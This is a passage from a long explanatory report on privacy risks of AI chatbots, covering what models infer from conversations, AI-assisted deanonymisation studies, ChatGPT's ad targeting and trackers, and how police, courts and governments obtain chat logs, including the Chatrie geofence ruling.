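| Age (four brackets) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

ChatGPT histories gave the best guesses about age, education and voting, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. On gender, the four sources' scores differ by only a few points, and a program that always guessed "man" would have scored about 0.74 because 174 of the 212 people were men.

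These results suggest that an assistant's operator can learn about as much about a person's basic traits as a search company can, at least in this small group. Google runs a search engine, a video site and an assistant, and could in principle combine the records from all three. The researchers tested each source separately, so they did not measure what combining them would add. By the logic of the odds example, combining them would add most where one source supplies clues that the others lack.

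### What one conversation about mental health reveals

A year of chats contains a lot of evidence about a person. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model could learn from a single conversation. To avoid exposing real patients, they took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had Claude play each person in a chat with a version of GPT. They told Claude to treat personal facts as private and not to volunteer them. GPT then read each transcript without seeing the profile and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, including age, occupation and history of counselling.

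GPT tried to infer about nine of the 21 facts in a profile from each conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. On average, its first guesses revealed 33% of a profile, or 41% counting a correct answer among any of three guesses. Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones, and people in serious distress revealed no more than those with mild symptoms.

In the study, GPT's first guess correctly identified the person's current or past mental health conditions in more than nine out of ten conversations. The study also found that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive facts about mental health, but that count allows three guesses per fact. One of the six facts is a distress rating with only three possible values, so three guesses were bound to include the right one.

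A chat about feeling low unsurprisingly reveals a history of depression, but GPT's first guess was also right about the person's age in 41% of conversations and about whether they had children in 45%. In the most revealing case, GPT recovered 15 of the 21 facts within three guesses. They described a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree, a child at home and a clinical job in a hospital, who had anxiety and depression and had recently stopped seeing a counsellor. These figures include facts that the simulated users stated outright as well as those GPT had to infer.

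Wang and colleagues compared their invented conversations with real counselling transcripts. Both revealed about nine of the 21 facts on average, but not the same ones. The severity of depression came up in 86% of the invented conversations and 27% of the real ones, while the speaker's sex was apparent in 25% of the invented ones and 86% of the real ones. The study therefore probably overstates what a real conversation reveals about illness and understates what it reveals about age, sex and education, which would be more useful for identifying the speaker.

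### Finding the person behind an account

Many people who write under a pseudonym rely on strangers not spending the hours it would take to identify them. Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI agents had removed this protection. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account handles, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person or abstain.

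The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in nearly all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers acknowledge that these people were much easier to identify than most users of pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page is not hiding their identity and has probably written freely about employers and projects. The researchers also left in details such as institutions and interests. A person who opens an account to ask about a divorce is likely to be more careful, and may have no detailed public page for the agent to find. The researchers could not avoid this bias entirely, because they could check the agent's answers only for people who had revealed who they were.

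The agents did much worse on harder tasks. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details partly removed. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research, and they believe their agent correctly identified nine. No answer key exists, so they had to judge the matches by hand.

In another test, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets, one from a general film forum and one from smaller film forums, and tried to match each user's two sets using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, the software matched 8.5% of users. The rate rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more, so opinions that are weak clues individually can be enough to identify someone when combined.

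When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, again at 90% precision, the share of people they found fell only from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. But every person in that test had a matching account. In real life, an investigator often doesn't know whether the target has one, and searching for an account that doesn't exist could lead them to accuse someone else.

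Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, the software could still find 9% of those people at 90% precision. The evidence for this is thin. By their formula, the software would have to produce a false match for no more than about one in a million people without a matching account. They tested about 5,000 such people, far too few to establish so low an error rate.

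### What removing names does and does not achieve

The harder tests better show what happens when a company or a university shares conversations without names. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the speakers in all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, including those with scientists. After several rounds of checking, they had 43 matches, or 3.4%. That share is small, but the participants had reason to expect that nobody would be identified. Outsiders cannot confirm the matches without asking the people concerned.

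Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The best AI systems identified just under half of the people. The researchers then made various changes to 143 interviews in which at least one system had identified the person. The table shows the average success rate of 12 systems on those 143.

| Change to the interview | Average success rate |
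|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Names of people, places and organisations masked | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

The starting rate of 75.1% is high partly because of how the researchers selected these interviews. It also concerns people with public web pages, so it does not indicate the risk for an average user. The differences between the rows are more informative. Masking names, the usual way to anonymise text, left most of the risk in place, and in 85% of the interviews at least one of the 12 systems could still identify the speaker. The identifying information is often in an ordinary phrase that combines a job, a project and a length of time, which masking software is not designed to remove.

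Stronger editing protects people better but makes the text less useful. The landlord's letter would be much safer with a false rent and false dates, but nobody could then use it to study whether an assistant gives sound advice about rent increases. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) argues that publishers should test anonymised text by trying to re-identify people from it, rather than by checking which words the software removed. Such a test would show the risk that remains at the time of publication, but it cannot account for later web pages or better AI systems, and a publisher cannot recall a file that others have already copied.

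Removing names still helps. A reviewer who opens the woman's chat will not recognise a neighbour at a glance, and a thief cannot search a stolen file for a particular person. Identification also becomes slower and less reliable, which may be enough to protect people nobody has a strong reason to find. Removing names does much less for a person with an unusual job and a public web page, and it does little to stop anyone from guessing the writer's traits, as the results for country and gender show.

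### When the inference is wrong

In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18 so that it could give them extra protection, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the clues: the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the service, how they use it, and how long the account has existed. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up.

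OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's age-detection system "is not perfect". TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were given the version for teenagers, which restricts some content. An adult can correct the mistake by giving Persona, an outside company, a live selfie or a government identity document, depending on the country. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or the document and that Persona deletes them within seven days. Even so, adults whom the system misclassifies have to hand over extra personal data to correct the mistake, and some of those in the article objected to this.

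The system also mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, The Decoder reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI could catch more minors by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then restrict more adults. Because adults are the majority, even a low error rate affects many of them. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors and the system catches 88 of them. If it also mistook 5% of the 900 adults for minors, it would restrict 45 adults, about a third of all the accounts it flagged. The 5% is illustrative, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for a small group in a large population.

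Errors in what a model infers about people are unlikely to affect everyone equally. If an operator's model made the same mistakes as the one Zaman and Garimella tested, its records would be wrong about women in technical jobs and older people with modern hobbies much more often than about young male programmers. A better model would misread fewer of them, but only by learning more about them, which would further reduce their privacy.

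Someone whom an agent wrongly names as the author of a stranger's log may never hear about the mistake, whereas an adult whom ChatGPT treats as a teenager can see the error and challenge it. Wen and Li found that when an agent's search results contained the right person but the agent gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. They decided not to publish their matches from the real interviews, partly because a mistake could implicate someone who had never taken part. If an agent attributed the woman's log to another tenant with a similar life, that tenant would have to explain an antidepressant she does not take and a divorce she is not planning, and she would find it hard to prove that she had not written the questions.

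## How profiles are used for advertising and persuasion

The most familiar commercial use of a profile is to decide which advertisements a person sees. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to some American users on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It extended them to 31 European countries on 24 August and had reached 89 countries by 21 October, when it had more than 100,000 advertisers by its own count. Only adults on the Free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, see the ads. An ad usually appears as a labelled card below ChatGPT's answer, with a headline, a picture and a link.

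### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

Suppose the woman lives in the United States, uses the free plan and asks in September what will happen to the tenancy if she and her husband divorce. A removal company wants to reach people who are about to move.

An advertiser on ChatGPT writes an ad in advance and supplies what OpenAI calls context hints, which describe the conversations where the ad might be relevant. The hints guide the matching but don't guarantee where the ad will appear. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes how the news site 404 Media tried this by buying two ads that began "ChatGPT isn't private". In its hint, 404 Media asked for people discussing privacy or current technology. The ads ran, which shows that almost anyone can buy one, but two ads are too few to show how closely the system follows a hint.

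When the woman sends her question, a language model built for the ad system uses several of her messages together to work out what she wants, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). The ad system is separate from the model that answers her. If she has left ad personalisation on, it can also use her past chats, ChatGPT's memories of her and the ads she has clicked or hidden, as OpenAI tells users in *Ads in ChatGPT*. It could then connect her question with the rent increase she asked about in May.

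Advertisers can also supply their own data. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains how to upload a list of customers' email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which identify individual phones. The advertiser may first hash each email address, which turns it into a string of 64 characters. The same address always gives the same string, so OpenAI can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches. Hashing therefore does little to hide a customer who has a ChatGPT account from OpenAI.

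An advertiser that uploads a list of people to OpenAI can show an ad only to them, exclude them, or bid more or less to reach them. For every use except exclusion, at least 25,000 people on the list must match ChatGPT accounts, and advertisers cannot see who matched. The minimum stops a company from uploading one woman's address and aiming an ad at her alone. OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours, but advertisers can keep using the audience in later campaigns, so some record of the matches must remain after the file is deleted.

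If several ads are eligible, OpenAI weighs their relevance against the advertisers' bids. It has not published the formula, but a common method in online advertising multiplies the bid by the chance of a click. In its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Suppose the removal company bids $4 and the system expects 1% of people like the woman to click, while an insurer bids $3 and can expect 2%:

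Removal company: $4 × 0.01 = 4 cents per showing

Insurer: $3 × 0.02 = 6 cents per showing

The insurer wins. If the woman is on the removal company's customer list and the company has doubled its bid for people on that list, its ad is worth 8 cents and wins instead. The result can therefore depend on her profile, which can change the estimate of whether she will click, and on a company's own records, which can change its bid. In February OpenAI had said that it would first show the ad most relevant to the chat, but it did not mention bids.

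Finally, advertisers can check whether an ad worked by putting OpenAI's pixel, code that reports events such as purchases, on their own websites. Since 17 August, the pixel has also collected hashed customer details from forms on those sites by default, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences*. OpenAI can therefore learn what some people do after they leave ChatGPT.

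OpenAI tells users that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never see their chats. But a click can still reveal something about the user, because advertisers may add a tag to an ad's link to show which campaign a visitor came from. If the removal company ran one ad with a hint about couples separating and gave that ad its own tag, it could guess why a visitor who arrived through the link was moving, without seeing any of her conversation. Once she entered her name in the quote form, the company could connect the guess to her. The guess would often be wrong, because the matching is loose, and OpenAI might reject such a hint.

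### What is different in Europe

Personalised ads were not available at first in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The exception does not list Britain, where ads had started earlier in August.

| Data | Where personalised ads are available | European Economic Area and Switzerland at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Used | Used |
| Approximate location | Used | Used |
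| Past chats, memories and reactions to ads | Used if personalisation is on | Not used |
| Advertisers' customer lists | Available | OpenAI tells advertisers to avoid them |

OpenAI will ask users to opt in before personalised ads begin, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* links the opt-in to European data protection rules. Europeans who decline will still get ads based on their current conversation and rough location.

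Outside Europe, OpenAI users who dislike personalised ads have to switch personalisation off, and they will still get ads based on the current chat. OpenAI does not tell users whether switching it off also removes them from advertisers' customer lists. It tells advertisers not to use these lists in Europe while personalisation is unavailable there, which suggests that it regards them as a form of personalisation. If so, the setting ought to cover them, but OpenAI should say so.

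The European version protects the woman's history better than it protects her current question. In September she might explain her marriage, income and lease in a single chat, and all of that can be used as context for an ad even if the system has no data from May.

### The limits OpenAI sets

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It shows no ads in temporary chats or to accounts it believes belong to people under 18, although its age prediction has mistaken some minors for adults. It bans political ads and keeps all ads out of conversations about sensitive subjects, including health, mental health and politics. Users can see why they got an ad and delete the data used to choose ads, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days.

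The rule on sensitive subjects is useful because people do discuss them with chatbots. Nearly half of the 300 American ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran, Lu and colleagues said they had discussed health with a chatbot, and 82% considered such conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Under this rule, the question about sertraline should not bring up an ad in February. But the rule limits only where an ad may appear. OpenAI does not promise in *Ads in ChatGPT* to ignore a saved note about the sertraline when it chooses an ad for a later chat about furniture. It says only that it uses "select signals" from a person's wider use of ChatGPT. Those signals may well exclude health, but users cannot check.

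The promise that ads do not influence answers is easier to test. Researchers could ask the chatbot the same questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers favour advertisers' products. They would need many questions, because a chatbot's answers vary even without ads.

In January 2026, before the first ad ran, US Senator Ed Markey warned OpenAI's chief executive and six others that ads in chatbots could exploit the emotional connection people form with them (Hajdari, 2026, *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*). Ad labels don't fully address this concern. A user may know that the card is an ad and still trust it more because it appears beneath a helpful answer.

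### What the advertising pays for

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they pay for access. Every answer costs the company money to compute, and most people cannot easily spend $8 a month, the American price of ChatGPT Go, on a chatbot. Less than 200 days after their launch, ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. Revenue per ad-supported user was higher, because many users were on paid plans or in countries without ads, but the figure suggests that ads covered a modest share of the cost.

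Ads can also be useful. Someone planning a renovation may be glad to hear of a local firm, and a small firm may reach customers it otherwise couldn't. People who don't want ads can pay for Plus, or stay on an ad-free version of the Free plan with fewer messages and without some tools, such as image generation. The second option matters for privacy because it lets people avoid ads without paying.

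The argument that ads fund free service is a much stronger case for having ads than for using people's histories to choose them. OpenAI evidently thought ads based on the current chat were worth selling in Europe. To defend personalisation the same way, OpenAI would need to show how much more money personalised ads bring in and how much more free service that money funds. It has not published either figure, though comparing European and American revenue would be a start.

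### Other assistants

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might later see an ad for boots. At launch the change did not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea, and users elsewhere could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta could combine the chats with what it had already learned from years of likes and friendships. But it said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads. This limit applies to the data itself, and in that respect it is clearer than OpenAI's.

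Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant that earns money from ads has a reason to look for a sale instead of the cause. The promise removes that incentive, but Anthropic still keeps conversations and memories, and it could change its mind, as it did about training on consumer chats.

Smaller services often rely on outside firms to place ads. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) note that many small chatbots have policies that allow chats to be used for behavioural advertising. The founder of one chatbot, DeepAI, told The Capitol Forum that it works with Koah and Thrad, two companies that place ads in AI services. When the publication collected 11 ads from DeepAI, the founder said Thrad had not served them, and Koah said it had not either. With several intermediaries involved, even the company that runs the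 chatbot may struggle to find out who chose an ad and what data they used.

### Trackers on chatbot sites

Data can also reach advertising companies through trackers, which are pieces of outside code that record what people do on a website or in an app. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine leading conversational services for IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. They tested all nine websites and the eight Android apps and found code from 44 outside organisations, including at least one advertising or tracking company on every service.

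Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent outsiders something derived from a conversation, such as its web address, its title, a prompt or a screenshot. They often also sent an identifier that could link it to the user. A web address alone was enough to be counted, so these services did not necessarily all share people's prompts. But some services let anyone with the address open the conversation, so a tracker that received the address could read all of it.

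Refusing non-essential cookies reduces the data sent to third parties but does not stop all tracking. Some trackers started only after the researchers accepted these cookies, but others started before they had made a choice.

Much of this leakage seems to be accidental. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) traced leaks to the code responsible and found that trackers often collect the title of the page a person is viewing. On a shop's website, the title might be "Garden chairs". A chatbot may generate the page title from the conversation, so the same code could send "Drinking wine with sertraline" to an analytics company. Many of the services in the study also leaked users' registered email addresses, which could identify the person who had the conversation.

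To market its own products, OpenAI sends cookie identifiers, internet addresses and hashed email addresses or phone numbers to social networks and other advertising platforms. It says it does not send them conversations.

### Whether a profile makes persuasion stronger

An ad card below an answer contains one short appeal. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026). An agent that can persuade a customer through conversation resembles what researchers have tested in persuasion experiments much more closely than a card does, although most of those experiments concern opinions, not purchases.

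In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. In half of the conditions, the opponent received facts about the participant such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without them. This means that when the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time (odds of 1.81 to 1).

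This is a large effect, but it combines the advantage of using GPT-4 with the advantage of knowing the participant. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than people. The facts may have helped, but this comparison does not establish that they did, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The estimate of the combined effect was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%.

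*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Tailoring arguments to the participant increased agreement by less than one extra point on average, on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The best instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, mainly by getting it to offer more facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

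The second study is better evidence about profiles, because it isolates the effect of the personal information and has about 85 times as many participants. It suggests that an operator trying to change people's minds would gain more from training a persuasive model than from learning their age and politics. Its results may not carry over to a model with a long memory, because neither experiment gave a model anything like the woman's year of conversations, in which she explains what she fears and what she can afford.

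Advertisers can also profit from much weaker effects than a debater needs. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) showed Facebook users beauty ads written for either extraverts or introverts (*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*). Matching the ad to the person's apparent personality raised purchases by about half. That increase may please a company, even though almost nobody who saw the ads did anything differently: the campaign reached some 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Other researchers objected that Facebook's software had helped decide who saw each version, so the groups may have differed in more than the wording of the ads they saw.

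A profile probably helps an advertiser more in choosing whom to approach, and when, than in choosing what to say. A removal company does not need an argument suited to a customer's personality if it can reach her in the week she decides to move. Debate experiments on personalised persuasion could not detect this advantage because the researchers assigned participants and topics at random. OpenAI could measure it by switching personalisation off for a random group of users and comparing their purchases with those of other users. Its tracking pixel already collects much of the data this would require.

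## How conversations leave the company through police, courts and breaches

OpenAI gives advertisers totals rather than conversations, but a conversation can still leave the company in four ways. The company may choose to send it to the police, a government may demand it, the other side in a lawsuit may obtain it, or an intruder or a carelessly chosen setting may expose it. Christakis describes these routes in the second part of the same study, published in June 2026, and points out that a single stored conversation is exposed to all four at once.

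### When the company tells the police

A referral to the police usually starts when a classifier flags a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers then read it and the conversations around it. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

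American law mostly lets the company decide whether to volunteer a user's conversations to the police. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law written for early email and remote computing services, allows but does not require a provider to disclose a user's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, restricts the government and not private companies, so the police need no warrant for a log that a company chooses to send them.

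In the best-documented case, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, in June 2025 but did not tell the police. She opened another account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, and then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The ban alone clearly did very little, but nobody can know whether alerting the police in June would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

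In its April statement, OpenAI describes its criteria as flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Looser criteria should help the company miss fewer attackers, but it will also send the police more conversations from people who were writing a thriller or venting about an ex-husband.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to an arrest or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also gave no error rate. Two hundred referrals is few for a service with more than a billion weekly users, so the reviewers presumably discard nearly everything the software flags. But the figure does not show how many of the people referred were dangerous or how many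 dangerous people the reviewers missed.

The reviewers' task is hard, as age prediction is, because they are looking for a very small group in a very large population. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning violence, and the software catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 100,000 harmless people, and fewer than 1% of the people it flagged would be planning violence. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones the outcome would still depend heavily on human judgement about strangers.

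OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was about a farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he would murder his young son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction. The dates imply that he was arrested around 20 June, so his case cannot be one of the 200 referrals from the third quarter.

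OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not promised to publish the most useful figure, the share of referrals where the police found a real threat.

### Reports of child abuse

OpenAI makes far fewer referrals about violence than reports about children. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. American law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, so the company has much less discretion over these reports than over referrals about violence.

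A report can include the illegal material and information about the user and the child. The centre reviews it and passes it to the police. The number of users reported is lower than the number of reports because, OpenAI explains, it may report the same person or image several times and also files supplements to earlier reports.

These reports are the best argument for letting an operator look at what people send. A child in an abusive image usually has no way to complain, and the operator may be the only outsider who ever sees it. The legal test is also clearer than it is for threats, because possessing such an image is itself a crime, whereas a paragraph about killing someone may be a confession, a plan or fiction. Software can recognise copies of known images by comparing their digital fingerprints, without interpreting anyone's intent. But OpenAI also reports "child endangerment", which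 can be as hard to judge from text as a threat. Its totals count reports, not how many children the police found or how many users they cleared.

### What governments can demand

Governments also ask OpenAI for data about particular users. The number of requests is small but growing quickly.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details without conversations | 224 | 620 |
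| Conversations and other content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI released content in response to 62 of the 75 requests, covering 84 accounts. It released data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests. These figures don't show how much was released from each account. A year of someone's conversations about her health, lease and marriage would count as one account.

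The Stored Communications Act sets different standards for different kinds of data. Roughly, investigators can get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, which in many cases no judge has to approve. They need a court order for other account records. They now generally need a warrant to get the contents of messages, and must persuade a judge that there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

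It is not entirely clear whether the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. For more than 20 years, American courts have treated what passes between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search terms as content. On this view, prompts and replies are content too, and the police need a warrant for both. Federal agents seem to agree, since they cited the Act when they applied for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn admits that they may have copied the wording from an old application for emails.

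A federal judge in California has since cast some doubt on this. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act in trying to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed in the lawsuits that followed the shooting. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reports.

This finding is narrower than a ruling that the Act does not apply. OpenAI had the burden of proof and did not meet it, in a dispute over sealing court papers, and another judge could hear a better argument and decide otherwise. But if other judges come to share Corley's doubt, users would lose a protection that many lawyers had taken for granted. The Act restricts what a provider may volunteer and sets out what paperwork the police need. Without it, users would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment and the company's own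 policy. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. The policy of xAI, which runs Grok, mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" but does not specify which one the company would require for a conversation.

Deleting a conversation may not keep it from the police. Investigators can ask a provider to preserve the records it already has while they seek a warrant. OpenAI has up to 30 days to erase a deleted conversation, so a request that arrives within that time can preserve one the user believes is gone.

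Governments can demand more data from an AI company when its assistant acts for users. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion among companies and civil society groups about tools connected to email, workplace messages and web browsers. These tools may handle private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and passwords. A government can obtain this data from the company only if the company keeps it and can link it to a user, so product design can determine what is available before any court is involved.

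### Searches that begin without a suspect

An ordinary warrant names a person or an account. In a reverse search, the police have no suspect and ask a company to identify everyone who was at a certain place or typed certain words. The most common kind is the geofence warrant, which covers every phone inside an area drawn on a map. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Pfefferkorn notes that they eventually made up over a quarter of all US warrants Google received.

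The leading case is *Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police still had not identified him more than three weeks later. They obtained a warrant for data from Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres.

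The search had three steps. Google first gave the police location records, without names, for the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside that radius. The police then picked three, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

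The government argued that none of this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, so the police had not needed a warrant. It relied partly on the third-party doctrine, which comes from two 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. Under this doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a business lose their constitutional protection when the government obtains it from that business. In *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018, the Court had declined to apply the doctrine to a week of location records from a mobile network.

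Six of the nine justices held that the police had searched Chatrie's data. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, reasoned that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location, even for two hours and even when Google holds the records. Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on, sometimes warning that their phone would not work correctly otherwise, and had not explained in the prompt how closely it would track them. The sixth, Justice Neil Gorsuch, reasoned instead that the location record was one of Chatrie's own "papers" or "effects" under the Fourth Amendment, and that Google merely held it for him.

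The Court left the warrant's validity to the lower court, which must decide whether each step had probable cause and described specifically enough what the police could take. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have gone further. She thought at least the last two steps were unlawful because the police chose whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge. They first asked for more data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine people they settled on had been to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

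The ruling will probably not help Chatrie. Courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant later proves defective, and this exception will almost certainly apply, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the Court had therefore issued mere advice. The ruling matters for later searches because the police now normally need a warrant for such records, however short a period they cover.

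### Whether the ruling protects prompts

Police can search by phrase as well as by location. In one child-protection investigation, an anonymous suspect showed an undercover federal agent some of his exchanges with ChatGPT, and the government obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to find the account they came from. Abdalla considers that request appropriately scoped, and it did target one person. But Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find the one account that entered a prompt can probably also list every account that entered it.

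Suppose a man in the woman's town dies in February after someone mixes his antidepressant with alcohol. The police ask OpenAI to identify everyone in the county who asked about sertraline and alcohol that month. The list might contain 300 people, including her. Earlier keyword warrants, served on search engines, depended on people typing particular words. A language model can sort conversations by subject, as OpenAI's researchers did with 1.5 million of them, so a request could in principle cover everyone who discussed the topic, whatever words they used.

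*Chatrie* offers good arguments for treating such a demand as a search. Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them. A chat history fits that description well, since users return to old chats and can delete them. She also refused to grant protection app by app, reasoning that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone.

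The opposing argument is that prompts differ from the location data at issue in the case. A phone records its owner's movements without further action by the owner, whereas a user writes and sends each prompt. Kagan also reasoned that location data are not "truly shared", because the user does not want a third party to see or use them. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question does want the company's system to use it, so a court that took Kagan's reasoning literally might apply the third-party doctrine to prompts.

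That reading seems too literal. People also want Google's software to sort their email and check the spelling in their documents, and Kagan treated both email and documents as protected. Gorsuch's approach would probably help users as well, since a saved conversation looks more like a person's papers than a list of map coordinates does. But before the decision, Pfefferkorn expected anyone who disliked the outcome to "split hairs" over it, as many lower courts had done after *Carpenter*. EFF, an American digital rights group, maintains that the Constitution already requires a warrant for chat logs, and it may well be right, but the Supreme Court has not said so.

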